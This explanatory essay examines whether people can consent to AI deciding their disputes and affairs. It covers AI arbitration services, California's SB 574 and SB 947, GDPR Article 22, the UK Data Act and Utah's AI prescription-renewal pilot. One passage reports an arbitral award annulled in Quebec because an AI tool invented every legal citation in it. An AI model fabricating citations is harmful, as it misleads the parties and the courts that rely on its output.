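Litigants in England and Wales cannot currently waive the right to a human judge in court. Vos considers the right so deeply embedded in the constitution that only legislation could change it, even for willing parties. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, commits judges to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Sir Colin Birss, then about to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, issued the statement after trials of AI for tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, has argued that AI should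 never displace the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

Italy's 2025 law on AI similarly leaves it to judges to interpret the law, weigh the evidence and make the ruling, so the parties to a court case can't agree to have a machine do so instead.

China's Supreme People's Court issued rules in 2022 that also forbid AI to decide cases in place of a judge, so people cannot choose a machine to decide their case. They can choose whether to use AI assistance and can stop using it at any time. This choice protects someone who distrusts a chatbot at the court's front desk. Vos says that judges in China also routinely consult sentencing programs, and the choice does less for defendants in those cases unless they can refuse the judge's use of the program.

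Brazil regulates judges' use of AI closely but gives litigants little choice. Its courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, according to figures Briggs cited. Judges who use AI must take training and are personally responsible for what they sign if they use a commercial model instead of one the court provides. The court's internal system must automatically record the use of AI, but judges may decide whether to mention it in the written decision. A litigant may therefore never learn that AI contributed to the ruling.

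Some British judges have been more open about using AI, though no rule requires it. Briggs mentioned a 2025 tax case in which the tribunal judge said in his decision that he had used AI to help produce it. The parties could then consider whether the judge had really decided the case and raise the point on appeal, but they learned that he had used AI only when they read the decision.

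## Can a contract send disputes to a machine?

The builder and the client cannot set up a machine court, but they may not need one, because the law already lets people settle a dispute outside the courts through arbitration. The parties agree by contract that a private person will decide the dispute and that the decision, called an award, will bind them both. The builder and the client could name a retired architect to rule on the tiles. If the loser refused to pay, the winner could take the award to a court, which would normally make it an enforceable judgment without rehearing the case.

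In the United States this system rests on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Courts must enforce written agreements to arbitrate, and they can cancel an award only on narrow grounds, such as the arbitrator's corruption, bias or misconduct, or a ruling that goes beyond the arbitrator's powers. A poorly reasoned award generally stands. This would be harsh on people who had never chosen arbitration, so their agreement is essential. The Supreme Court has called arbitration "a matter of consent, not coercion" (quoted in Evans 2026, *The Silicon Arbiter*). It is not obvious why people who may agree to be bound by an architect's mistakes may not also agree to be bound by a program's.

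### A machine with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, the construction dispute scheme described in the first section, keeps a human in charge, at least formally. It is limited to cases of up to $25,000, according to Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*, so the builder's $15,000 claim would qualify.

The machine drafts the award, and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, before the draft is written the builder and the client can check the summary of what they filed and comment on the system's timeline, its account of each side's position and its list of key issues. They take no part after that, and they do not see the draft award or the system's analysis of the key issues, which the human arbitrator reviews and can send back with comments.

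The builder can therefore correct the machine's account of an argument but cannot answer its reasons for rejecting that argument. Parties lose nothing in that respect, since they don't see a human arbitrator's draft either. But an arbitrator who works alone reaches a view before writing it down, while the arbitrator here starts from the system's draft. The association trained the system on its own construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). The draft is thus a prediction of what earlier arbitrators would have said, including any leaning they shared.

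The association now claims savings of 35–45% in cost and, as before, 20–25% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported in February that the association had also said a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The two claims about time don't fit together well, since a fall from 60 days to 30 is 50% and one from 75 to 45 is 40%. Both are the association's own figures, and neither can have come from a record of finished cases. As of March 2026, the system had not yet produced its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

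In January the association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, had told the Wall Street Journal that requests to use the tool were flooding in. Both statements can be true, because one party's request achieves nothing unless the other agrees. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, gives this as part of the reason for the lack of awards. A building contract signed in 2024 could not have named the tool, so for now most parties would have to agree to use it after a dispute has begun, when one of them often gains from delay. The number of awards may rise as disputes arise under newer contracts with a suitable clause.

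The association has tried to win people over with a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same system to predict how an arbitrator might rule on one party's submission. This could make agreement to use the AI Arbitrator rarer, because a client who is predicted to lose has a reason to refuse it. If each side submits only its own version and is predicted to win, both may agree, but on the basis of one-sided predictions.

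### A machine with nobody behind it

In early 2025 the startup Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus, which decides disputes without a human arbitrator. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai, the First True AI Judge, the Future of Dispute Resolution* (2025) reported the company's claims that Arbitrus could fully replace human arbitrators, cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000 and decide within 72 hours. According to the product description on Legaltech Hub, the parties upload evidence, conduct discovery and file briefs, and can cross-examine witnesses if necessary. The program can request more information from them before it issues a binding decision. Either party can start a case once a dispute arises, so presumably their contract already names Arbitrus.

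*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) claims that the program performs as well as human arbitrators. Its makers tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded the opinions themselves. They reported no invented material, no incomplete answers and only two sources that did not support the point. Gandall and McLaren run the company behind the program, and the paper is meant to sell it. The reported results mostly show that the opinions were complete and the citations sound. An award can cite only real cases and still reach the wrong result, and because the disputes were hypothetical, no losing party had a reason to look for errors.

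The price is less impressive than it first appears, too. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate what a very efficient human arbitrator would charge in a dispute worth just under $75,000:

(3 + 5 + 3 + 10 hours) × $500 = $10,500

They say that real arbitrations cost far more, but the flat $10,000 fee would save only $500 compared with such an arbitrator, and it would use up two-thirds of the builder's claim. At that price, Arbitrus suits large commercial disputes. Companies with disputes that large have lawyers to read the clause, so they are the easiest to trust with the choice.

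The makers have bigger plans and predict an "Arbitration State", a private system of mass adjudication that gradually takes work away from the public courts. In *Schor*, the case about the broker's counterclaim, the Supreme Court said litigants cannot consent to that kind of loss on the courts' behalf, although the rival there was a government agency, not a private company.

### Does the 1925 Act cover a machine?

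Whether anyone can rely on a ruling from Arbitrus depends on what "arbitration" means in the Federal Arbitration Act, which tells courts to enforce agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration". *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) argues from the Act's text, structure and history that when the Act passed in 1925, the word meant a decision by a "person". If so, federal law does not require courts to enforce an agreement to use a machine, and each state can decide whether to allow it. Horton prefers this gradual approach to either banning machine arbitration or giving it the Act's full protection.

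Evans, a Boston lawyer, reads the Act the same way but says people can still validly agree to let a machine settle their dispute, just as they could agree to flip a coin or follow an astrologer's instructions. That contract would bind them, but the result would not be an award that a court must confirm under the Act.

Suppose the machine orders the client to pay the builder $15,000 and the client refuses. If the architect had made the order, the builder could ask a court to confirm it, and the client could raise only the narrow objections the Act allows. To enforce the machine's order, the builder would have to sue the client for breaking a promise to abide by it. The client could then raise the usual defences to a contract claim, such as that the clause was unfair. The builder might well win, but only after the wait for a court that the machine was meant to avoid.

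Evans supports this reading with two Supreme Court cases. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Court gave the Act's words the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), it held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for reviewing an award, and Evans reasons that they cannot redefine "arbitrator" by contract either. The grounds, such as corruption and partiality, also seem written for somebody who could take a bribe or favour a friend.

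Imre Szalai, a law professor whose work Evans discusses at length, makes the strongest opposing case. The merchants who promoted the Act wanted quick, practical ways to settle disputes, and Szalai argues that its open approach to what counts as arbitration leaves room for parties to choose a machine. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, similarly told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. But she questioned whether a court would enforce an award that no human had signed.

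The answer depends largely on whether the word "arbitrator" meant a human in 1925 or whether all arbitrators just happened to be human. A dictionary from the period that defines an arbitrator as "a person" is consistent with both views. The comparison with a coin doesn't settle the question, because a coin ignores the evidence, and a program that reads the contract and gives reasons does much of what distinguishes an arbitrator from a coin. Evans replies that such programs only simulate judgment. That reply will persuade fewer people as the programs improve, but the argument from the Act's wording doesn't depend on it.

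The argument about corruption and partiality is better, because it concerns what a court could still check. If a company had secretly trained its program on awards that favoured landlords, a tenant who lost would need grounds for cancelling the decision, and would have to stretch "partiality" to cover an engineering choice. Courts might accept that. If they didn't, they would be enforcing decisions they had no real way to review, and Evans notes that the Constitution tolerates decisions outside the regular courts partly because judges can review them.

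For now, a company that pays for a fully automated decision may be unable to collect on it. The AI Arbitrator carries less of this risk because a human signs the award, but Evans requires more than a signature. The arbitrator must actually review the machine's work, have the knowledge and evidence to assess it, be able to reject it, and take personal responsibility for the result. A person who only looks for obvious errors, or whose institution discourages departures from the draft, is not acting as an arbitrator. Evans thinks the association's scheme meets this standard, and on paper it does. But in a dispute over $15,000, the arbitrator's time is probably a large part of the cost, so some of the promised saving must come from the arbitrator spending less time on the file.

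### What courts do when an arbitrator uses AI

American lawyers had hoped that *LaPaglia v. Valve* would show how far an arbitrator can rely on a machine. A man in a dispute with the video game company Valve accused his arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case and of combining claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed his petition without ruling on either complaint. The case raised no question of federal law, and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 minimum for a federal court to hear an ordinary claim between citizens of different states.

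The AI Arbitrator now accepts only cases worth less than $75,000, so challenges to its awards will usually go to state courts, and courts in different states may rule differently.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court addressed this question in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. Justice Martin Sheehan cancelled an arbitration award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court held that handing over the core of the decision was a serious procedural failing, but it did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

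An American court might be more forgiving. Horton told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation alone would probably not be enough to overturn an award, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. An award with no genuine citations is more extreme, since it suggests the arbitrator checked nothing.

Both disputes began when an arbitrator allegedly delegated work that the parties had given to him or her personally. A builder and a client who had chosen a machine to decide their dispute would have little basis for the same complaint.

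### California's ban on delegation

California has now written the arbitrator's duty not to delegate into statute, with no exception for parties who want a machine to decide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, after final votes of 75–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. The text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Arbitrators also may not rely on information that such a tool generates outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment. The arbitration section sets no penalty. Like most California laws, the statute should take effect on 1 January.

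It is unclear how the ban applies to drafting tools. The version the Senate considered in January also barred arbitrators from delegating any task to AI if doing so "could influence procedural or substantive decisions", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). That would have covered even summarizing the file, because a summary that leaves out an email can change the result. The final text omits this clause.

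Legislators removed some of the bill's prohibitions, which could mean they chose to allow AI summaries and drafts as long as the arbitrator decides. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said in July that the prohibitions generally seemed to restate one principle in different words. If so, removing some of them changed little. The disclosure rule supports the more permissive reading, since legislators would have little reason to regulate how arbitrators rely on AI-generated information if they meant to forbid all use of it.

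Damages are a hard case. The amount owed is surely part of the decision, and in some cases all of it, but 77% of respondents to a 2025 survey that Evans cites thought it appropriate for arbitrators to calculate damages with AI. An arbitrator who asked a language model to work out the cost of relaying the tiles might break the rule. Using a spreadsheet would not break it, because the statute covers only systems that can generate text, images and other synthetic content. It therefore does not cover a program that applies a fixed formula, even if the arbitrator relies on it completely.

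The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, warning that such safeguards could impede responsible uses of the technology. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the earlier wording would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. The final text is shorter but keeps the sentence about delegating "any part" of the process. The association's best defence is its claim that a human always decides. To prove that claim, it would probably have to publish how often its arbitrators change the machine's draft.

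It could also show the parties the machine's analysis of the key issues. That analysis may well be information generated outside the record, and if so, the arbitrator must disclose it. Disclosure would slow the process by a few days, but the builder could then respond to the machine's reasons before they became an award.

The ban may have the least effect on Arbitrus, the most automated service, because it restricts what an arbitrator may delegate. When two companies name Arbitrus in their contract, there is no human arbitrator to do the delegating. A court could avoid this result by reading the section to mean that every arbitrator must be human. That is probably closer to what the legislators wanted, but the section does not clearly state it.

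A rule requiring disclosure and consent would also have prevented what the plaintiff in *LaPaglia* complained of. It would have left the builder and the client free to use a machine knowingly, so the lack of an exception for willing parties needs a separate justification. The best one is that companies would take advantage of such an exception by putting consent to a machine in their standard terms.

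### Can federal law override the ban?

The ban may not survive a legal challenge, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that single out arbitration for worse treatment. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Civil Code 1670.15* explains this rule, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a California law against compulsory arbitration in employment contracts.

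The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought SB 574 was safe from pre-emption because it only guides the use of AI and does not affect which claims go to arbitration. That reasoning seems incomplete, as a rule about how arbitrators work can also prevent a form of arbitration that both parties chose. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks pre-emption, since Supreme Court precedent bars state policies that interfere with arbitration's "fundamental attributes". A language model's help does not seem to be a fundamental attribute, because arbitrators worked without it for most of the Act's history. A challenger would do better to argue that the parties' freedom to choose their own procedure is fundamental.

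A challenger could also argue that SB 574 treats arbitrators more strictly than judges. It forbids arbitrators to delegate, but for judges it only requires the state's Judicial Council to review its existing standard on AI and revise it if necessary. California could reply that the statute doesn't single out arbitration, because it also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI.

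If Horton is right that the Act protects only decisions by a person, it protects the AI Arbitrator, whose awards a human signs, but not Arbitrus. California could then ban Arbitrus but might have to tolerate the AI Arbitrator. Yet the words of SB 574 fit the AI Arbitrator better than Arbitrus, so the state may have restricted the service it has less power to restrict and missed the one it could have banned. Each step is open to dispute, and a court that read either statute differently would reach another result.

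### Agreeing without reading

The case for letting willing parties use a machine is weaker when one of them never noticed agreeing. American companies routinely put arbitration clauses in standard terms that the other side accepts without negotiation. Horton cites a 2019 finding that 81% of Fortune 100 companies' consumer contracts contained such clauses, and a 2017 estimate that they covered 60 million non-union American workers. Disney once tried to use the terms of a Disney+ streaming trial to send a wrongful death lawsuit to arbitration, according to Business Law Today's *California's S.B. 82 Narrows Reach of Consumer Arbitration Agreements*.

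Horton expects machines to spread first in this kind of arbitration. Judges usually have to explain their decisions, but arbitrators often give no written reasons, so a program that cannot explain its ruling would hardly stand out. Many of these cases are simple disputes about debts or whether a worker is an employee, and legal prediction tools had done best in those areas by 2024. Companies also have a new reason to want cheap decisions, because lawyers have begun to file thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, knowing that the company has to pay the arbitrators.

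Suppose 5,000 delivery drivers each claim $1,000, and each case costs the company $2,000 in fees. The company faces $10 million in fees over claims worth $5 million, so it may settle even if it expects to win most of them. If a machine decided each case for $50, the fees would fall to $250,000 and the company could afford to contest the claims. Drivers with weak claims would lose their bargaining power. Drivers with strong claims might do better, since a settlement pays everyone a fraction of their claim and a ruling could pay them in full. But that depends on how well the machine, which the company would have chosen, decides cases.

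Choosing a program also gives the company an advantage, because it can test the program before signing the contract. It could run 10,000 invented disputes through several products and write the most favourable one into its terms. With a human arbitrator, it can study past awards but cannot run such a test. The customer, who will probably have one dispute in a lifetime, has no reason to test the programs.

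The American Arbitration Association expects to extend the AI Arbitrator to consumer and employment disputes. The service is opt-in, but parties can agree to it before or after a dispute arises. Unless the association rules it out, a clause in a phone contract might therefore count as opting in. A customer who scrolled past that clause three years before a dispute would then be treated as having opted in, just like a builder who chose the machine after a dispute arose, with the evidence in hand.

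Evans proposes that if Congress ever authorises machine awards, each party should have to agree specifically, after a clear statement that a computer program will decide instead of a person. A standard-form clause would not be enough. The proposal would also require tests for bias, programs that can explain their decisions, clear rules on liability, and new grounds for cancelling an award, such as a malfunction. Congress might keep some disputes, such as employment discrimination claims, for human arbitrators.

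A separate signature would help, though people also sign things without reading them. Asking customers after the dispute has begun would be better, because they would then know what they stood to lose, but it would also let the company refuse whenever delay suited it. A one-sided clause could solve this by committing the company, in its standard terms, to accept the machine if the customer asked for it. The customer would keep the right to a human arbitrator until then. The human arbitrator would have to remain affordable, or the customer would have little real choice.

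Such a clause puts the company at a disadvantage, because customers would tend to ask for the machine when they expected it to favour them. Companies would offer it only if they trusted the program to be accurate or saved enough on fees to make up for this. It would also not help the builder, whose client would keep the slower procedure. To be sure of an answer within a week, the builder needs the client to agree to use the machine when they sign the building contract. The builder should have to point out the clause and explain it before the client signs.

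## Which laws let people consent to automated decisions?

When a bank, an employer or a benefits office uses a machine to make decisions, it usually makes that choice itself, and the person affected can only accept or resist it. The legal effect of their consent depends on where they live. In the European Union, consent can make a solely automated decision lawful. In the United Kingdom, most organisations don't need consent to make one. From July 2027, a Californian employer who wants to dismiss somebody will need a human involved in the decision, whatever the worker prefers. In Utah, patients can ask a machine to renew a prescription, but only because the state waived the rules against it.

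### Consent as permission

Suppose the builder, a sole trader, asks a European bank for a loan while waiting to be paid for the kitchen. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The bank can let a program decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the builder, a law authorises it, or the builder has explicitly consented.

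Any clear action is enough for ordinary consent, but explicit consent needs an express statement, such as a signed form or an email, according to the 2020 consent guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. A builder who signs under the words "I agree that a computer program alone will decide my application" has consented explicitly, but one who scrolls past the same sentence and presses "continue" has not. This standard is stricter than the consent by conduct that the US Supreme Court accepted in *Wellness*.

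Whether consent is "freely given" depends on what happens to people who refuse. If a bank sends them to a loan officer who applies the same criteria and offers the same rates, consent to the automated decision is freely given. If refusing ends the application, the consent is invalid and the bank needs another legal ground. Many real offers fall in between because the human option is slower or costs more. Disputes over websites that ask visitors to pay or consent to tracking raise the same issue.

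Job applicants are in a weaker position. The Board's guidelines treat consent from current or future employees as suspect because people who want a job can hardly refuse the employer. They accept it only where refusing has no bad consequences. Even an employer that offers a real choice, as the Philippine company did with its interviews, puts applicants who refuse at a disadvantage if it draws any conclusion from their refusal. A cautious European employer would therefore hide each applicant's choice from whoever does the hiring.

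Even valid consent does not make the machine's decision final. Under Article 22(3), the bank must still let the builder get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Unlike someone who agrees to arbitration, the builder can't give up the chance to have the result reopened.

The duty to provide human review may take up little of a lender's staff time. If a bank gets 10,000 applications, refuses 3,000 and hears complaints from a tenth of those it refused, its staff spend 150 hours on reviews at half an hour each, compared with 5,000 hours if they decided every case. The saving depends on most refused applicants not complaining. Reviewing complaints also doesn't help the applicant in Bygrave's example, who accepted a poor offer because it looked fair.

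Consent to the bank's program may not cover a credit score produced by another company, either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The builder might then have agreed to the bank's automated decision when the credit agency's score had in effect already led to the loan being refused.

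### The proposal to widen the contract exception

Many organisations prefer to rely on the exception for contracts instead of asking for consent. That exception has been fairly narrow, because it is hard to call a machine "necessary" if a human could do the job equally well. However, the EU's privacy regulators adopted guidance in 2018 that allows for cases where an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need a program to make the first cut.

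In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this test as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data laws. Under the proposal, a company could claim that an automated decision was necessary even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

A study for the European Trade Union Institute tested the proposal on cases that workers had already won. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information or authority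 to change the outcome. Under the proposed wording, the study argues, Uber could have replied that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers. That would strengthen Uber's defence, although a court might still doubt that closing an account without hearing the driver was necessary.

The proposal is not yet law. Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the text with the European Parliament, resisted parts of it. The first Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, a move campaigners welcomed in EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the language of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory notes still seem to let a company automate a decision that a human could have made.

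According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the Council settled its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the two will then negotiate. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies.

Both the Commission's version and the May draft keep explicit consent as an exception, and both keep the right to human intervention afterwards. But if the contract exception expands, fewer banks will have a reason to ask for consent. The builder would then lose the chance to refuse an automated decision in advance and could only contest it once it was made.

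### Machines first, humans on request

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most kinds of serious decisions by machine alone if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate business interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

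A British bank therefore needn't ask the builder before its program decides. The builder can't refuse the program, or demand it if the bank prefers loan officers. An applicant who wants a machine may still be better off than in the EU, provided the bank wants to use one too. A European bank that relies on consent has to keep a real human option open for everybody who refuses, and some banks will find it cheaper to offer no automated decisions at all. A British bank only needs enough staff for the people who object afterwards.

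For sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion, politics and trade union membership, consent is as important as before. A decision based on such data may be fully automated only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which it is based, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

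The builder might apply for insurance against being unable to work and agree that a program may consider an old back injury. If the insurer then adds a purchased credit record that the builder never agreed to, the decision no longer rests entirely on consented data, and the insurer must use the second route or have a human decide. This requirement gives the builder more control than the bank's applicants have, though perhaps less than it seems, since an insurer can ask for consent to everything on one form.

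A benefits office can't assess a disability claim without health data. A claimant with no other income can't realistically refuse, so their consent seems no freer than a job applicant's. An office that wants to automate these claims would do better to rely on a statute than on consent, because a statute at least requires legislators to defend the scheme in public.

### A human the worker cannot decline

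On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. No other American state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate its output, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

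The worker must also receive a written notice and can ask for a description of their own data. GovBuddy's summary mentions an exception when the worker consents, but the text of the law contains none.

A worker who thinks the manager is prejudiced and would rather trust the software seems to lose out under this law. It doesn't let the worker choose to rely on the software alone, and it allows the manager to be the human who corroborates the software's output. A supervisor's evaluations even count as supporting evidence.

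For example, suppose a manager likes 100 good workers and dislikes another 100, and software wrongly marks ten in each group for dismissal. The manager reviews the cases and saves the jobs of six workers in the liked group but only two in the disliked group. The review therefore helps both groups, but the disliked workers are now twice as likely as the liked ones to be wrongly dismissed, with eight losing their jobs compared with four. With the software alone, both groups would have faced the same risk.

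Some employers may decide that the corroboration and notices required by SB 947 are too much trouble and go back to leaving dismissals to managers, which the law doesn't restrict. If a manager acting alone would wrongly dismiss two favourites and twelve other workers, the workers the manager dislikes end up worse off than they were under the software. The law therefore helps a worker who distrusts the manager if it adds a human check to the software, but harms that worker if it leads the employer to stop using the software.

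The law leaves room for an arrangement that would suit such a worker better. An employer could promise that no manager may dismiss anyone for poor performance unless the software's record supports it. Dismissal would then require both a human and a machine, so it would not rely solely on either. Employers have little reason to offer this, but a union might bargain for it.

A collective agreement can waive the whole Act if it does so explicitly, sets out wages and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. An individual worker cannot waive the Act this way. This difference is sensible because employers could put a waiver in the papers that every new employee signs, like the arbitration clauses in standard terms, while a union has some bargaining power and can ask for something in return.

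The law covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so it doesn't stop a company from rejecting applicants by machine alone. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which sets out successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators took "deactivation" out of the main rules and replaced "worker" with "employee", so drivers like those in the Uber case may find the law harder to use. They also removed a worker's right to sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation.

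### Oversight that consent cannot remove

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, also requires human oversight whatever the affected person wants, but at a different point. This requirement covers "high-risk" systems, including many used to hire or dismiss workers, score people's credit, grant public benefits and help courts reach decisions. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, who can disregard the output or stop the system.

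Human supervision does not generally require a human to decide each case. One trained employee might supervise a program that handles thousands of loans, so the builder could still consent to a solely automated decision under the GDPR. But the builder can't agree to an unsupervised system, because the duties of the maker and the bank apply whatever an applicant signs. A service like Arbitrus would probably need a human supervisor if it operated in the EU, even for two companies that both preferred not to have one.

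Most of these limits on choice have not taken effect yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed to postpone them, as Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform* explains. Legislators separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the reform package so that they could extend the deadline before it passed, and Parliament approved the changes in June.

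### Utah's prescription machine

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. State and federal law did not allow this. Utah waived its requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Patients' consent alone would not have made the pilot legal.

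The patient answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. If the program finds no problem, it approves 30, 60 or 90 more days of a drug that a human has already prescribed. It refers uncertain cases to a clinician. The program covers about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances and injections, and can't start or change a treatment. Techdatorom, a small technology site, gave the price as $4 a renewal in *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026).

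The plan is to reduce human checks in stages, but accounts of the stages differ. As Healthesystems describes the contract, a physician approves renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, and physicians then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the 250 checks apply to each class of drug, which would mean many more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. A patient asked to consent would want to know which account is correct.

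For at least the first seven months, the pilot was in its first phase and a physician authorised every renewal, although one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work". Patients were therefore choosing something closer to the AI Arbitrator than to Arbitrus.

Results from the first five months are encouraging, within limits. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first physician or a second one found 97% of them appropriate. Physicians thought the program was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. For every 1,000 requests, that is about 22 renewals that neither physician supported and about 87 needless referrals, so the program seems to err towards caution.

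The 97% agreement rate is probably too high. A second physician reviewed cases where the first had hesitated, which could only raise the rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the program had gathered, so they might have missed anything the patient forgot to mention. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered making access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. The state has also begun an independent review of the results.

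In April the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. An early official update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet.

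By October, Utah had expanded the programme to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators.

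In 2026, by contrast, California's legislature passed AB 1979, a bill to stop health providers from using AI to independently perform any clinical task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Under that rule, a Californian could not choose what Utah plans to offer, even for a routine prescription.

### Who the rules are for

These laws are based on different assumptions about the people they protect. EU legislators wrote the consent exception for people who can weigh an offer sensibly if they won't be punished for refusing, but who may still regret accepting. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, workers chose no better than chance, which gives some reason to doubt that people can weigh such offers sensibly. The right to human intervention helps people who chose badly, if they find out that they did.

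The British rules suit people who don't much mind who decides until something goes wrong, and who then notice and complain. A confident borrower who is refused a loan fits this description better than a disabled claimant or an applicant who got a slightly worse offer than they deserved.

SB 947 protects people whose consent means little because refusing their employer is too risky. Employees are often in that position, but the bill makes no exception for an employee who has good reason to fear the manager more than the software.

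Utah's legislators assume that patients can sensibly choose convenience but can't test a prescribing program, so the state examines the program before allowing the choice. This approach fits people's knowledge better than the other models do, but the soundness of a patient's choice then depends on the state's testing, and the published results so far come from the company's own doctors.

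## When does the price of a human decision make the choice unfree?

In Utah's pilot, a patient can renew a prescription through a chatbot for about $4 or pay whatever a doctor charges. Few people would say that the low price forces anyone to use the chatbot. But suppose a court that has always provided judges for free introduces a free program to decide cases and starts charging £1,000 for a judge. A litigant with little money could fairly complain that the court had pushed them into using the program. The machine is cheaper in both cases, so a price difference alone can't make a choice unfree.

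### Offers, threats and what a person was already due

Philosophers of coercion usually start by distinguishing threats from offers. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Many theorists have thought that only threats coerce.

To apply these definitions, we need a point of comparison for judging whether the person would be better or worse off. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, called this the baseline. It could be what normally happens or what morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick classed it as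 a threat because the slave would prefer the moral baseline. Critics have doubted that the recipient's preference should decide which baseline to use.

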